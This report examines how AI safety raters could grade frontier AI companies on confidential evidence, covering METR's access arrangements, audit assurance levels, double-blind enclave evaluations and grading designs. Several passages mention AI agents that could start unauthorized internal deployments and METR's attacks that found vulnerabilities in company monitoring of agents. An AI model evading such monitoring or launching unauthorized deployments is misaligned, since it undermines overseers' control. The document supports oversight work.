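These reviews covered only Anthropic, so they can't show how it compares with other companies. In its *Progress Report* (2025), METR planned to assess the risk of losing control of AI across each company, instead of one model at a time, and combine the results into public assessments of the industry. METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026.

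The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to specific non-public information, such as how they use these models internally, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that helped METR negotiate the agreements, adds that the information covered the models' capabilities and alignment and the companies' control measures. METR could also read the models' chains of thought, according to *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a copy of METR's announcement on the news aggregator Backlist.

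METR wrote a private report for each company and, in May, published the *Frontier Risk Report* on all four. The companies could approve non-public evidence after METR had written the private reports, apparently before METR used any of it in public. Neither METR's progress report nor Neal & Leroy's announcement mentions rules on withdrawing from the pilot or comparing the companies. Overall, METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small deployment without permission, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation.

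A rater would probably find the private reports more useful than the public one. Each covers a single company, and METR wrote all four in the same period, presumably with similar methods, which a fair comparison requires. But the companies had agreed to a project with a public report on the industry, and they might have refused to take part in a ranking.

METR says the pilot demonstrated how to run such assessments periodically, but on 23 October 2026 its *Featured Research* page still listed only one *Frontier Risk Report*. According to the same page, METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies have given it access and tokens to run their models.

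METR has also tested some companies' internal safeguards directly. One of its employees spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, according to METR's *Updates*. In October, METR reported on a similar three-week test at OpenAI with someone from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The testers found new vulnerabilities at both companies. A rater could hardly have found these by asking the companies whether they monitor their agents, since both could truthfully have answered yes.

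### Working from inside Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic gave four METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Under the terms Anthropic announced, it cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can question these publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

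NDTV lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as off limits to METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that Anthropic can redact similar categories of information. The difference matters because METR can challenge a redaction only if it has seen the passage.

Anthropic does not offer these terms to every evaluator. It is developing three tiers:

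- In the first, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing a chapter on chemical and biological weapons, is in this tier.
- In the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public.
- In the third, which METR is in, they have similar publication rights and access like an employee's.

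On 5 November, METR published a report on whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. The report came from a separate project that had begun before the six employees moved in. Anthropic provided internal data over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and METR also interviewed staff. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic's redactions limited what METR could say about its more detailed estimates.

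Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions make it harder for others to check METR's work. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about. This concern is reasonable, but the secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead, and outsiders can't tell which reason weighed more.

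METR criticised the company despite the redactions. After reading the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, along with other internal data, METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", which a rater with only that version could not have known.

### Did any of this produce a grade?

| Engagement | What assessors saw | Control over publication | Grade for the company? |
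|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of GPT-5 before release, 2025 | Early versions, some with fewer safeguards; chain of thought for several groups | OpenAI had to approve the text | No |
| METR's review of Anthropic's pilot report, 2025 | Full report, internal evidence, answers to questions, one formal interview | Anthropic reviewed the text and changed nothing | No, but METR rated 16 claims |
| METR's review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026 | Full report, answers to over two dozen questions | Anthropic had a veto; METR reworded one point | No, but METR rated 15 claims |
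| METR's review on automated research, May 2026 | Non-public materials, some from an earlier review | Not stated in METR's summary | No |
| METR's pilot with four companies, February and March 2026 | Internal models, chain of thought, non-public information | Companies could approve non-public evidence | No |
| METR's study of Anthropic's pace, August to October 2026 | Internal data, staff interviews, private risk report | Anthropic required redactions | No |
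| METR's team inside Anthropic, from October 2026 | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see | No veto; METR can challenge redactions | None announced |

None of these engagements, the best-documented cases of confidential access, led to a public rating. The AI Safety Index and the other ratings described earlier rely on public documents or on answers that the rater then publishes. A less prominent rater may have based a grade on confidential evidence.

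METR's published ratings of individual claims, which it based partly on confidential evidence, come closest to a public safety rating. But they measure how well Anthropic argued for its conclusions, so a company with poor safeguards could score well by admitting that its risk was high and giving good evidence for this. The two sets of ratings also cover only Anthropic and assess different claims about different models, so they can't be used to compare companies, or to compare Anthropic cleanly from one set to the other.

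## What would a rater need to see, and how could it stay confidential?

The conclusions a rater can draw from confidential evidence depend on how much of the company the assessors saw and how much they took on trust. In January 2026, two groups of researchers proposed scales for describing this. One ranks audits of AI companies by how much confidence their findings deserve, and the other ranks the access that outside testers get to a company's model.

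### How much confidence an audit deserves

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four "AI Assurance Levels". The lead author, Miles Brundage, works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit. His 47 co-authors include employees of METR, Apollo Research and SaferAI, which would probably get more work if audits became common. Not every co-author endorses every claim.

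| Level | Scope | Access | Duration | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited (AAL-1) | One AI system and the decisions about it | Queries to several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents; written statements by management | A few weeks to a few months | No glaring problems in what the auditor checked, if the company told the truth |
| Moderate (AAL-2) | One or more systems and wider company practices | Partial view of the model's inner workings; samples of logs; records of decisions and incidents; interviews across departments | Months at least | The company did what it claims in the areas sampled, barring deliberate concealment |
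| High (AAL-3) | All company activities | Full view of every model; authority to examine any system or decision; continuous monitoring | Several years | Findings are very likely true, and only sophisticated deception would escape |
| Very high (AAL-4) | All company activities, plus the hardware and the monitoring tools | Several independent teams; tamper-evident logs; unannounced inspections | Continuous | Findings hold even if the company is trying to cheat |

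A higher assurance level means more confidence in the findings, whether good or bad. For example, an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

Limited and moderate assurance differ mainly in how much the auditor relies on the company's word. At limited assurance, auditors could notice that a written policy contradicts a public commitment, but probably not that staff ignore it. At moderate assurance, they rerun some of the company's tests, read records of decisions and interview staff from several departments. This can expose sloppy work and cherry-picked results, but a company trying to deceive them could still hide a whole model. High-assurance auditors would look for hidden models by tracking how the company uses its computing power, since a large secret training run would leave a gap in the records.

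Brundage and colleagues estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at limited assurance and $1 million or more at moderate assurance. The two highest assurance levels could cost several million dollars a year. At those prices, auditing all nine companies in the AI Safety Index once would cost $2.7 million to $5.4 million at limited assurance and at least $9 million at moderate assurance.

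The best practice of early 2026 reached only limited assurance, according to Brundage and colleagues. They count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first audits at this level, but write that some other industries would not accept such an engagement as an audit, and that frontier AI auditing as they define it does not yet exist. They recommend limited assurance as a minimum for all frontier companies and moderate assurance as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They thought moderate assurance could be ready by mid-2026. They thought high assurance could possibly follow by early 2027 and very high assurance by late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon.

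METR has since placed employees inside Anthropic. Brundage and colleagues suggest embedding auditors this way to monitor a company continuously, and both of the highest levels require continuous monitoring. But high-assurance auditors could examine anything they chose, whereas Anthropic reportedly keeps some kinds of information from METR.

### How much access a tester gets

The second scale covers only tests of models for dangerous capabilities. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into what testers can do with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have. It combines these into three levels, each of which includes everything in the level below.

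| Level | Model access | Information | Time | Matching standard in the EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send prompts, read the answers and chain of thought, use versions without refusal training, switch filters on and off | Topics in the training data, the system prompt, statements about internal tests, how the safety filters work and perform | At least 20 business days | "Best practice" |
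| AL2 | Grey-box: also train the model further on the tester's own data, see the probability of each word, see how filters respond | Also tool settings and a detailed description of how the company ran its tests | At least 20 business days | "State of the art" |
| AL3 | White-box: also view and change the model's internal calculations, test the filters separately | Also a breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts, rules on staff access | More than 20 business days | "More innovative" |

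The last column refers to the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Its signatories promise to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the Code doesn't specify what this means in practice. It does distinguish between the three standards in the table, and Charnock and colleagues matched their levels to these. They read the Code as requiring signatories to provide at least AL1, but acknowledge that it leaves room for disagreement and that following best practice may not be enough to comply.

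Companies often give testers less than AL1. For instance, outside evaluators had a week or less to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues report that, under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. They found no company that had given evaluators longer than that, though xAI apparently has. They also knew of no outside evaluator with white-box access to a model whose weights were secret.

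A rater could not use these levels directly as grades. A company that gives testers full grey-box access for one week would not qualify for any level, because even AL1 requires 20 business days. The time requirement also doesn't distinguish AL1 from AL2, although Charnock and colleagues describe AL1 as leaving testers too little time to design their own tests. Reporting model access, information and time separately would be clearer, and would fit their advice that companies need not offer the same level of each.

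The two groups also use the same terms differently. Charnock and colleagues count reading the chain of thought as black-box access, while an appendix to *Frontier AI Auditing* lists it under grey-box access. If a company told a rater that it gives testers "grey-box access", the rater would have to ask what the testers could do.

### What would settle four typical indicators?

A rater also needs evidence about the company itself. Brundage and colleagues list 37 kinds of sources that an auditor might use, only five of which are public. The table applies their list, with a few additions, to four typical indicators.

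| Indicator | Documents | Interviews | Systems and tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests | Full internal test reports, transcripts, danger thresholds | Staff who designed and ran the tests | A version of the model without refusals, for rerunning a sample of tests |
| Protection of model weights | Inventory of copies, lists of who has access, earlier security reviews, incident reports | Security staff, engineers who handle the weights | Access logs, a permitted attack by outside specialists |
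| Monitoring of internal use | List of models in internal use, rules for staff and AI agents, records of computing use | Engineers who use the models, staff who review alerts | Monitoring dashboards, a sample of alerts, harmless test violations |
| Record of release decisions | Release checklists, approval messages, written objections, minutes | Whoever approved the release, anyone who objected, board members | The company's ticket or message system, with original dates |

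For dangerous-capability tests, the rater wants to know whether the company tried hard enough to find dangerous abilities and reported the results honestly. Assessors could choose some of the company's tests and rerun them on a version of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests. The transcripts may contain dangerous details, such as information about specific pathogens, so only biology or cybersecurity specialists with strong security should read them. These specialists could tell the rater which results were confirmed without sharing the transcripts.

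Assessors can judge how well a company protects its model weights without seeing the weights. They would start with an inventory of every copy, including early versions and any that the company has sent to a customer's data centre. They would then check who can reach each copy and whether the company has fixed the problems that earlier reviews found. Penetration testers, who attack a system with its owner's permission, could try to reach the weights. Their success would reveal a weakness, but even if they failed, a government's hackers might succeed with more time and skill.

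The full findings of a security test would help thieves, so they should stay with screened security specialists and the lead auditor. The rater could manage with a statement of what the testers attacked, how capable an attacker they simulated, and whether serious weaknesses remain.

Monitoring of internal use is harder to check, because the company decides which models to mention. Records of computing use could reveal a model the company left out. Assessors could follow a few alerts from the first warning to the final decision, and commit some harmless violations to see whether anyone notices. METR's three-week attacks on monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI were a more demanding version of this second test. Monitoring logs may contain employees' messages and customers' data, so a small team should read them on the company's premises. The company could remove names first, but the assessors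 should choose which alerts to examine.

The record of release decisions requires the least technical skill to assess. Assessors would choose several releases themselves, including a model that only staff use, and ask for everything the decision-makers had at the time. The original dates on these records would show whether anyone approved a release before the tests finished. Separate interviews with the person who approved a release and someone who objected to it could show whether the minutes omit a serious dispute. Two or three people with experience of corporate governance could do this work in a room at the company. The company might have to withhold legal advice, but it could list each document it withholds, with its date and author.

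An audit at limited assurance could help with dangerous-capability tests and might show how the company decided to release one model. A rater would need moderate assurance to judge the company's usual release process, its basic security or how it monitors internal use. Even then, the auditors would be assuming that the company had not hidden any models from them. Only high assurance could largely rule out hidden models.

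### Keeping the evidence confidential

A non-disclosure agreement is the simplest protection. It lets a company sue an assessor who leaks, and professional bodies could add their own penalties. But it only deters leaks, and a lawsuit can't make leaked security plans secret again. Companies can also control how assessors handle the evidence. Charnock and colleagues point to practices in other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically, access only to what each person's task requires, and logs of every file an assessor opens.

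A company can let assessors read its most sensitive documents in a reading room on its premises, under escort or on company computers, so that the documents never leave. This works well for short documents such as minutes and security plans, but less well for large collections of logs unless assessors can search them with proper tools. Because the company controls the room, it could also learn a lot about an investigation from which files the assessors open.

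A company may also want to vet the assessors. Background checks make deliberate leaks less likely, and different assessors can handle different subjects so that nobody sees everything. Export controls may restrict what foreign nationals can see, which could be a problem for an international panel like the one that grades the AI Safety Index.

Raters pose an additional risk because they compare competitors. An assessor who has studied security at OpenAI might carry useful ideas to Google without copying any documents. Merging companies handle a similar problem with "clean teams", whose members see both sides' secrets but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. A rater could likewise bar its assessors from advising any company it rates and make them wait before taking a job at one.

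Staged redaction protects information after the assessors finish. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board, senior executives and, in some cases, regulators. Other employees and relevant government bodies could get a lightly redacted version, and the public could get a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair. An arbitrator could settle disputes about what to remove. The public would still have to trust the auditor about the missing passages, as it does when METR judges Anthropic's redactions.

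The last option is technical isolation, which lets outsiders use confidential material without holding a copy. For example, a company can let testers query a model over a network while the weights stay on its own servers. Information can still leak, since researchers have shown that the probabilities a model gives for each word can reveal details of its design.

Brundage and colleagues also suggest letting an AI model summarise documents that are too sensitive to share. Someone would have to check a sample of the summaries against the originals, because a person who read only a summary couldn't tell whether it had left something out. Zero-knowledge proofs, which cryptographically prove a statement about data without revealing the data, are still too slow for large-scale use.

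### The double-blind test of a Gemini model

All these arrangements protect the company, but testers also need to keep their prompts secret. If a company sees the prompts, it could train its next model on them, even by accident, which would inflate that model's score. Testers have had to choose between sending their prompts to the company and asking for a copy of the model's weights, which companies almost never give.

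*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced on 27 August 2026 that Google had tried a way around this choice with one of its own models. AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without seeing its weights or showing Google their prompts. AVERI used unpublished prompts from MLCommons, a group that develops AI benchmarks, and the Singapore institute used its own. OpenMined, a non-profit, supplied PySyft, the software that coordinated the tests. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute had tried the method in 2024, but only with the old GPT-2 model and a public dataset, so neither side had a secret to protect.

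The tests took place in a secure enclave on Google's cloud service. An enclave depends on secret numbers that the manufacturer builds into a chip. The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, so the cloud provider cannot read it. The chip also signs a digital fingerprint of the software in the enclave, and both parties can compare that fingerprint with the one for the software they agreed to use.

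Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe seven steps:

1. The company prepares the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator prepares its prompts and any code for analysing the answers.
2. One party starts the enclave and pays for it. This party can switch the enclave off but gets no other special powers.
3. Each party asks the enclave for the signed fingerprint of its software.
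4. If the two sets of code have to fit together closely, the parties can first exchange a dummy model and dummy prompts to practise with.
5. Each party uploads its code and secret material to the enclave, and can black out parts of the code.
6. Each party reviews the other's code. A program confirms that the blacked-out parts use only commands from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. Both parties then approve the test.
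7. The enclave runs the code and sends the result to one party or both, as they agreed beforehand.

MLCommons took its prompts from a reserve that no model had processed. They covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's answers, and had its own staff judge them. The Singapore institute used prompts meant to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined, Google DeepMind could not see either group's prompts or the answers to them, and neither group could see the model's weights.

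None of these three accounts gives scores. Isaac and colleagues refer readers to the technical report for the findings, but Trask and colleagues report only that the tests ran, not how often the model gave harmful answers. The pilot shows that two organisations can each trust an enclave with a real secret, but it gave raters nothing they could use to grade Google.

The pilot was also a fairly easy case. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025) dates from July 2025, so the model was over a year old when Google announced the pilot. The model ran on a single Nvidia H100 processor, while the largest models would need a cluster of connected enclaves, which Trask and colleagues leave to future work. They estimate the computing overhead at under 5%, based on earlier figures from Nvidia, and say that legal agreements and code review now delay such tests more than the hardware does.

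### What the enclave leaves to trust

The protection was weaker for the evaluators than the seven steps suggest. Google found it too difficult to run Gemini using only open-source components, so the evaluators could not inspect all the code or check it against the approved list. AVERI had to trust that none of the unchecked code would copy its prompts out of the enclave. Trask and colleagues write that AVERI knew some code would go unchecked and accepted the arrangement.

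Google was also both the cloud provider in the test and the owner of the model, so the enclave had to hide the prompts from the company hosting it. An enclave protects its users from a dishonest cloud provider as long as that provider doesn't conspire with the chip's manufacturer. But Google's own services signed and verified the report showing AVERI which software was running. Outsiders can't independently check the enclave's operating system by rebuilding it from its public code, because the copy they get won't be identical.

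Trask and colleagues disclose these problems, and there is no sign that Google misused its position. But each of the paper's authors works for one of the five organisations involved. Running the enclave on another company's cloud, with a verification service that Google doesn't control, would be a stronger test.

The evaluator can't see the weights, so it needs another way to confirm that they belong to the model customers use. Trask and colleagues don't describe such a check, though Brundage and colleagues expect one at moderate assurance. Google can't see the prompts or answers, so it would struggle to challenge a score it thought was wrong. A second evaluator with access to the prompts could judge the same answers again without showing Google the prompts.

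Despite these weaknesses, the method could improve the part of a rating that depends on benchmarks. A rater could run the same secret prompts on every company's model and reuse them the following year, with less risk that a company had trained on them.

### Why testing a model doesn't settle how a company behaves

Suppose Gemini had refused every harmful prompt in the pilot. Its score would be the same whether Google had achieved this through years of careful work or had released the model before finishing its own safety tests and been lucky.

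Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to judge a whole company by one part of it, and they describe four ways this can happen. An auditor might examine a well-behaved public model while staff use a more dangerous one internally. The company might change the filters or tools around a model after the test. A model that is safe in a simple chat might do harm as part of an agent that can run programs, while one with dangerous abilities might be safe behind good controls. And a company might guard its public service well but store the model's weights carelessly. A double-blind test would miss all four, even if the enclave worked perfectly.

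An enclave could in principle process documents too. A company could upload its release records, and a program could report how many releases were approved before launch without showing anyone the records. But the program can only check what the company uploads. If someone left out the one release that skipped its safety review, the program would correctly report that every release in the file had approval. An assessor could find the missing release only by comparing the file with other evidence, such as records of computing use or the memory of an engineer who was there.

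## How could confidential evidence enter a public grade?

An assessor may read a company's confidential records and learn which safety practices it follows, but the rater still has to turn that knowledge into a grade without publishing the records. The grade can depend heavily on the method used, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a rater scores companies on ten practices worth 10 points each. Company A follows eight but has published evidence of only five. Company B follows six and has published evidence of all of them. The rater offers both companies a confidential check, which A accepts and B declines.

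If the rater treats undisclosed practices as absent, A scores 50 and B scores 60. But each company might have every practice it hasn't disclosed, so the public evidence shows only that A's score is between 50 and 100 and B's is between 60 and 100. The check finds that A has three of the five practices it hadn't disclosed, which raises its score to 80 and puts it ahead of B.

### Four designs

| Design | Result for A | Result for B | Whom readers must trust | What readers can check |
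|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 80 | 60 | The rater, for everything it saw in private | That the grade is at least as high as the public evidence supports |
| Two scores | 50 public, 80 verified | 60 public, none verified | The rater, for the 30 points between A's scores | The public scores, item by item |
| Confirm or deny | 80, with an auditor's signed statement | 60, no statement | The auditor for the facts, the rater for using them correctly | The public evidence, and the auditor's method and ties to the company |
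| Range | 50 to 100 before the check, 80 after it | 60 to 100 | Whoever does the checking | The starting range, and how much is still unchecked |

Publishing only the grade is the simplest design, and credit rating agencies do something similar with what borrowers tell them in private. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) comes close to proposing this design for AI companies. Auditors would sign non-disclosure agreements, interview staff, visit offices to watch safety tests, and grade a company's safety framework from A to F on each of seven criteria. In the example, though, readers would see 80 next to 60 without knowing that somebody had checked only the 80. They also couldn't tell whether the rater had been lenient to keep its access.

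Publishing two separate scores makes the first of these problems visible, because readers can see that A has a verified score of 80 and B has none. Readers can also recalculate the public score of 50 themselves, and if the rater got that wrong, they would have reason to doubt the 80 too. But the ranking of A and B changes depending on which score a newspaper quotes.

An independent auditor could check the confidential evidence and tell the rater only whether the company meets each indicator. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) describes a suitable format, in which each promise in a company's framework is broken into controls, which are specific measures that an assessor can mark as implemented or not. For example, a company might promise to keep a model's safety case accurate after release. A safety case is a structured argument that a model is safe enough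 to use. The controls for that promise might be a quarterly review of threats and two named employees who monitor the case. The wording has to be precise about details such as how often reviews happen, or a company that last reviewed its threats two years ago could still pass.

No type of reviewer is an obvious choice for this work. The same paper compares six and finds that the four biggest accounting firms are good at compliance reviews and at keeping secrets, but know little about frontier AI. Evaluation groups like METR know the technology but had never done a compliance review when the paper came out. The paper suggests that companies that want both kinds of expertise hire an accounting firm with an evaluation group as subcontractor. It also warns that auditors may be too generous because they want to keep large clients, which is a reason for the rater, rather than the company, to choose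 and pay the auditor.

When a grade is published as a range, each check narrows it by 10 points, either by raising the bottom after a yes or lowering the top after a no. A's range narrows to a single score of 80, but B's stays at 60 to 100, so the evidence doesn't support ranking the two companies unless B's refusal counts as evidence too.

A rater should probably combine these designs. It could publish the public score and the range side by side, and use an auditor's answers to narrow the range. The rater would still be assuming that everything the companies have published is true. Without that assumption, both ranges would start at 0.

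### What A's score gives away

The rater has kept A's records confidential, but readers can still learn something about them from A's score. Anyone can count A's five published practices, so when the score rises from 50 to 80, readers can work out that A has exactly three of the other five. This narrows the possible combinations of those five practices from 32 to ten. Readers can do this even if the rater publishes only the 80, as long as they know the indicators and their weights. If the score had risen to 100, or not risen at all, they would have known whether A had each of the five.

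Unequal weights can reveal much more. Suppose A's five undisclosed practices are worth 6, 9, 11, 12 and 13 points, and its published ones 49 in total. Each of the 32 combinations of undisclosed practices adds up to a different number. If A's score rises by 27 points, to 76, readers can work out that it has the practices worth 6, 9 and 12 and lacks the other two. If the one worth 13 points is a programme to catch employees who steal model weights, potential thieves can learn from the score that A doesn't have one.

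Separate grades for each subject leak more confidential information than a single total, because each covers fewer practices. But a single total can hide a serious failure. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* advises against one overall grade, partly because a framework that gets an F for credibility and robustness doesn't deserve praise even if it gets an A for everything else. In the example, where all practices have equal weight, a company that lacks only the most important one still scores 90.

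For anyone who still wants a total, the paper suggests multiplying the scores for effectiveness, adherence and assurance, so that one very low score makes the total low. Its formula also gives each category a weight, but the weights wouldn't affect the ranking because they multiply every company's total by the same amount.

The leak is often harmless, because it reveals that a practice exists but not how it works. Before publishing, the rater could list every combination of confidential findings that fits the planned score and show the company how many there are. It could also keep its weights secret or let each reviewer decide them. The Future of Life Institute leaves the weights to its reviewers and then averages their grades. But readers then couldn't recompute the score.

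### What letter grades hide, and what they cost

Letter grades hide a company's exact score only if several possible scores share a letter. On the usual American school scale, a B covers 80 to 89. Scores in the example are multiples of ten, so a B would reveal that the company scored 80.

If the rater instead used three broad grades, with "high" starting at 70 and "middle" at 40, A would move from middle to high after its check. Readers would learn only that A has at least two of its five undisclosed practices, which leaves 26 of the 32 possible combinations. The drawback is that A would get the same grade as a company with all ten practices. And if the check had found only one undisclosed practice, A would have stayed in the middle grade with B, and its staff might have wondered whether the check was worth the effort.

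Broad grades can still leave the public better informed if they persuade more companies to take part. Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018), in *Coarse Grades*, show this with a model in which companies know their own quality and applying for certification has a cost. In one example, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Say that the trouble of applying is worth 40 points of reputation to a company. With exact scores, a company applies only if its score minus 40 is higher than the average quality of the companies that stay out. The company at the cutoff *x* is indifferent, so

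*x* − 40 = *x*/2,

which gives *x* = 80. Only the top fifth apply, and the public knows almost nothing about the rest.

With a simple pass mark at 50, companies that pass have an average quality of 75 and the rest average 25. Passing is therefore worth 50 points, which exceeds the cost of 40, so half of all companies apply. The public's typical (root-mean-square) error about a company's quality falls from about 21 points to 14, even though nobody publishes an exact score. A mixed scheme that gives exact scores to companies above 80 and only a pass to those between 40 and 80 reduces the error to about 10 points.

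A pass mark is more informative than exact scores only if the cost of applying is above about 31 points. Below that, the mixed scheme is still the most informative of the three. For an AI company, the cost could be high because it would include lawyers' time and the risk of a leak. But the benefit would probably be smaller than in the model, which assumes that the public knows nothing specific about companies that don't apply, whereas B would still have its public score of 60.

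Existing labels fit the theory fairly well. Harbaugh and Rasmusen found grading data for 174 voluntary environmental labels in rich countries, and only five of them gave exact grades or more than a few levels. By contrast, all five mandatory labels were that detailed, since their issuers didn't need to persuade anyone to take part.

Vague grades may also make a rater harder to corrupt. Pollrich and Wagner (2013), in *Informational opacity and honest certification*, argue that less precise disclosure limits feasible bribes and so reduces the risk that companies capture the certifier. This matters most if the rater publishes only a grade, because readers then have little other information to judge by. But a company just below a grade boundary may have more to gain from a small favour than it would with exact scores.

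### When a company refuses

A company gains from a check only if it has practices it hasn't published, and the more it has, the more it gains. In the example, B could gain up to 40 points if it had four undisclosed practices. Its refusal therefore suggests that it has few or none, which is true. If checks cost nothing, refusing would be very hard to explain. The companies with the most to show would accept first, readers would think less of the rest, and the best of those would then want a check too.

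But checks do have drawbacks, and B might have had a good reason to refuse. Perhaps the rater's assessors had no secure way to read B's security plans. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access "without adequate justification", and that someone arbitrate disagreements between the two sides. A rater could apply this to one indicator at a time. It would ask B for its reason and offer another arrangement, such as a different assessor or a reading room at B's offices. If B still refused without a good reason, the rater would score the practice as absent and explain that the score was due to the refusal.

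Readers also need to know which companies the rater offered to check. Otherwise they can't tell a company that refused from one that was never asked.

### Who chooses what gets checked?

Suppose the auditor has time to check only three of A's five undisclosed practices. If A chooses which three, it will offer the three it has, and all will pass. A rater who takes them as typical would assume that the other two also exist and give A a score of 100. If the auditor chooses at random, it will find on average 1.8 of the three practices it checks, and the same method will give A its correct score of 80 on average.

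Ranges don't remove the bias. When A chooses, its range becomes 80 to 100, with the true score at the bottom. If the choices were random, the range would be 68 to 88 on average.

A strict rater could count the two unchecked practices as absent, which would give A the right score of 80. But A could still choose which evidence the auditor sees for each practice, such as the records of its most careful release. It could also keep the auditor from checking its published practices. If A did not actually follow one of those, its true score would be 70, but it would still get 80.

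The auditor should therefore choose at random which practices to check, from both published and undisclosed ones. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* likewise has the assessor test a random set of controls for each objective. Random selection makes a check less attractive to companies, because the check can then lower their scores.

### Bad results and second attempts

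A company risks little by agreeing to a review if it can hide a bad result. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* lists four options for what a company might publish after a review: nothing, a statement that the review happened, a summary, or a detailed report with planned improvements. In the cheapest approach it describes, the company announces the review and decides whether to reveal the result, so it could advertise the review without disclosing that it had failed.

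A rater would need the right to lower a score without asking the company, and the contract should grant that right before the check begins. OpenAI's published terms for outside testers would not allow this. The rater could still keep the details confidential. If it found a serious security flaw at A, it might give A a fixed time to repair the flaw before publishing the lower score, since a sudden drop could alert attackers. The length of the delay shouldn't depend on how embarrassing the result is.

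Companies should also not be able to withdraw after a bad result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that developers could privately test several versions of a model on the Arena leaderboard, then called Chatbot Arena, and publish only the best result. In a simulation, this let a weaker family of models overtake a stronger one.

The same trick would work with assessors. Suppose A deserves 80, but each assessor is equally likely to give it 70 or 90. One check gives 80 on average. If A can publish the better of two checks, it can expect 85, and with the best of three, 87.5. To prevent this, the rater could announce each check before it starts and report every withdrawal. Brundage and colleagues also want standard contract terms so that companies can't shop around for a favourable auditor.

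### Expiry dates and appeals

A company may not keep up a practice after it has been confirmed. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings expire after a fixed time, or automatically when something important changes, such as the model version or its safety settings. They suggest examining areas that change slowly, like governance, once or twice a year, reviewing releases and incidents when they happen, and monitoring a model's behaviour continuously. They admit that there is no agreement on how big a change must be to require a new check.

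Suppose two of A's three confirmed practices apply only to a model it has since replaced. Its score of 80 should then become a range of 60 to 80, because the rater knows that six practices exist and two don't, but no longer knows about the other two. If all the findings from the check had expired, A's score would return to a range of 50 to 100.

Regular review dates also stop companies from choosing a moment when everything looks good. But employees may behave better just before a review they expect, which *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* calls "review-time behavior". It points out that this can be useful if the review comes just before a model's release, when care matters most. A bad review could then delay the release, though, so companies would probably resist this timing.

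The company should be able to correct mistakes before the rater publishes a score. Brundage and colleagues would let it point out factual errors, add missing evidence and respond to draft conclusions. Its objections would go on record, and an arbitrator would settle any remaining disputes. These appeals should be about facts, not whether the company deserves a better grade.

Even honest appeals push scores up, because companies have no reason to report mistakes in their favour. Suppose the rater overlooks one practice that company A has and credits A with another that it lacks. The two errors cancel out, and A gets the correct score of 80. A then appeals against the first error, wins, and ends up with 90. The rater could catch some unreported errors by asking a second assessor to recheck a random sample of the practices it has credited.

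## How do other industries rate companies on confidential evidence?

Outside assessors already rate technology companies, corporate borrowers and nuclear power plants using evidence that the public never sees. Some of these arrangements are decades old, so they show how confidential access affects grades and why companies agree to it.

### Privacy and free expression

The closest precedent, the Global Network Initiative (GNI), involves some of the same companies. Google and Microsoft helped to found this alliance of companies, civil society groups, investors and academics in 2008. Its member companies promise to protect users' privacy and freedom of expression when governments demand data or the removal of content. The *GNI Assessment Toolkit* (2024) describes how GNI checks whether they keep that promise.

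A company that joins GNI reports on itself after its first year. An outside assessor then examines it every two to three years. GNI accredits and trains the assessors, but the company picks which one to use and pays the fee.

The assessor reviews the company's procedures, for example whether it asks governments to put their demands in writing. The assessor then uses case studies, usually eight, to check whether staff followed those procedures. GNI suggests that four of them cover specific government demands and at least two cover how the company looks for risks in advance. The case studies should draw on original documents and interviews with the people who handled each case. The company may draft most of the report, but the assessor must verify it and is responsible for its contents.

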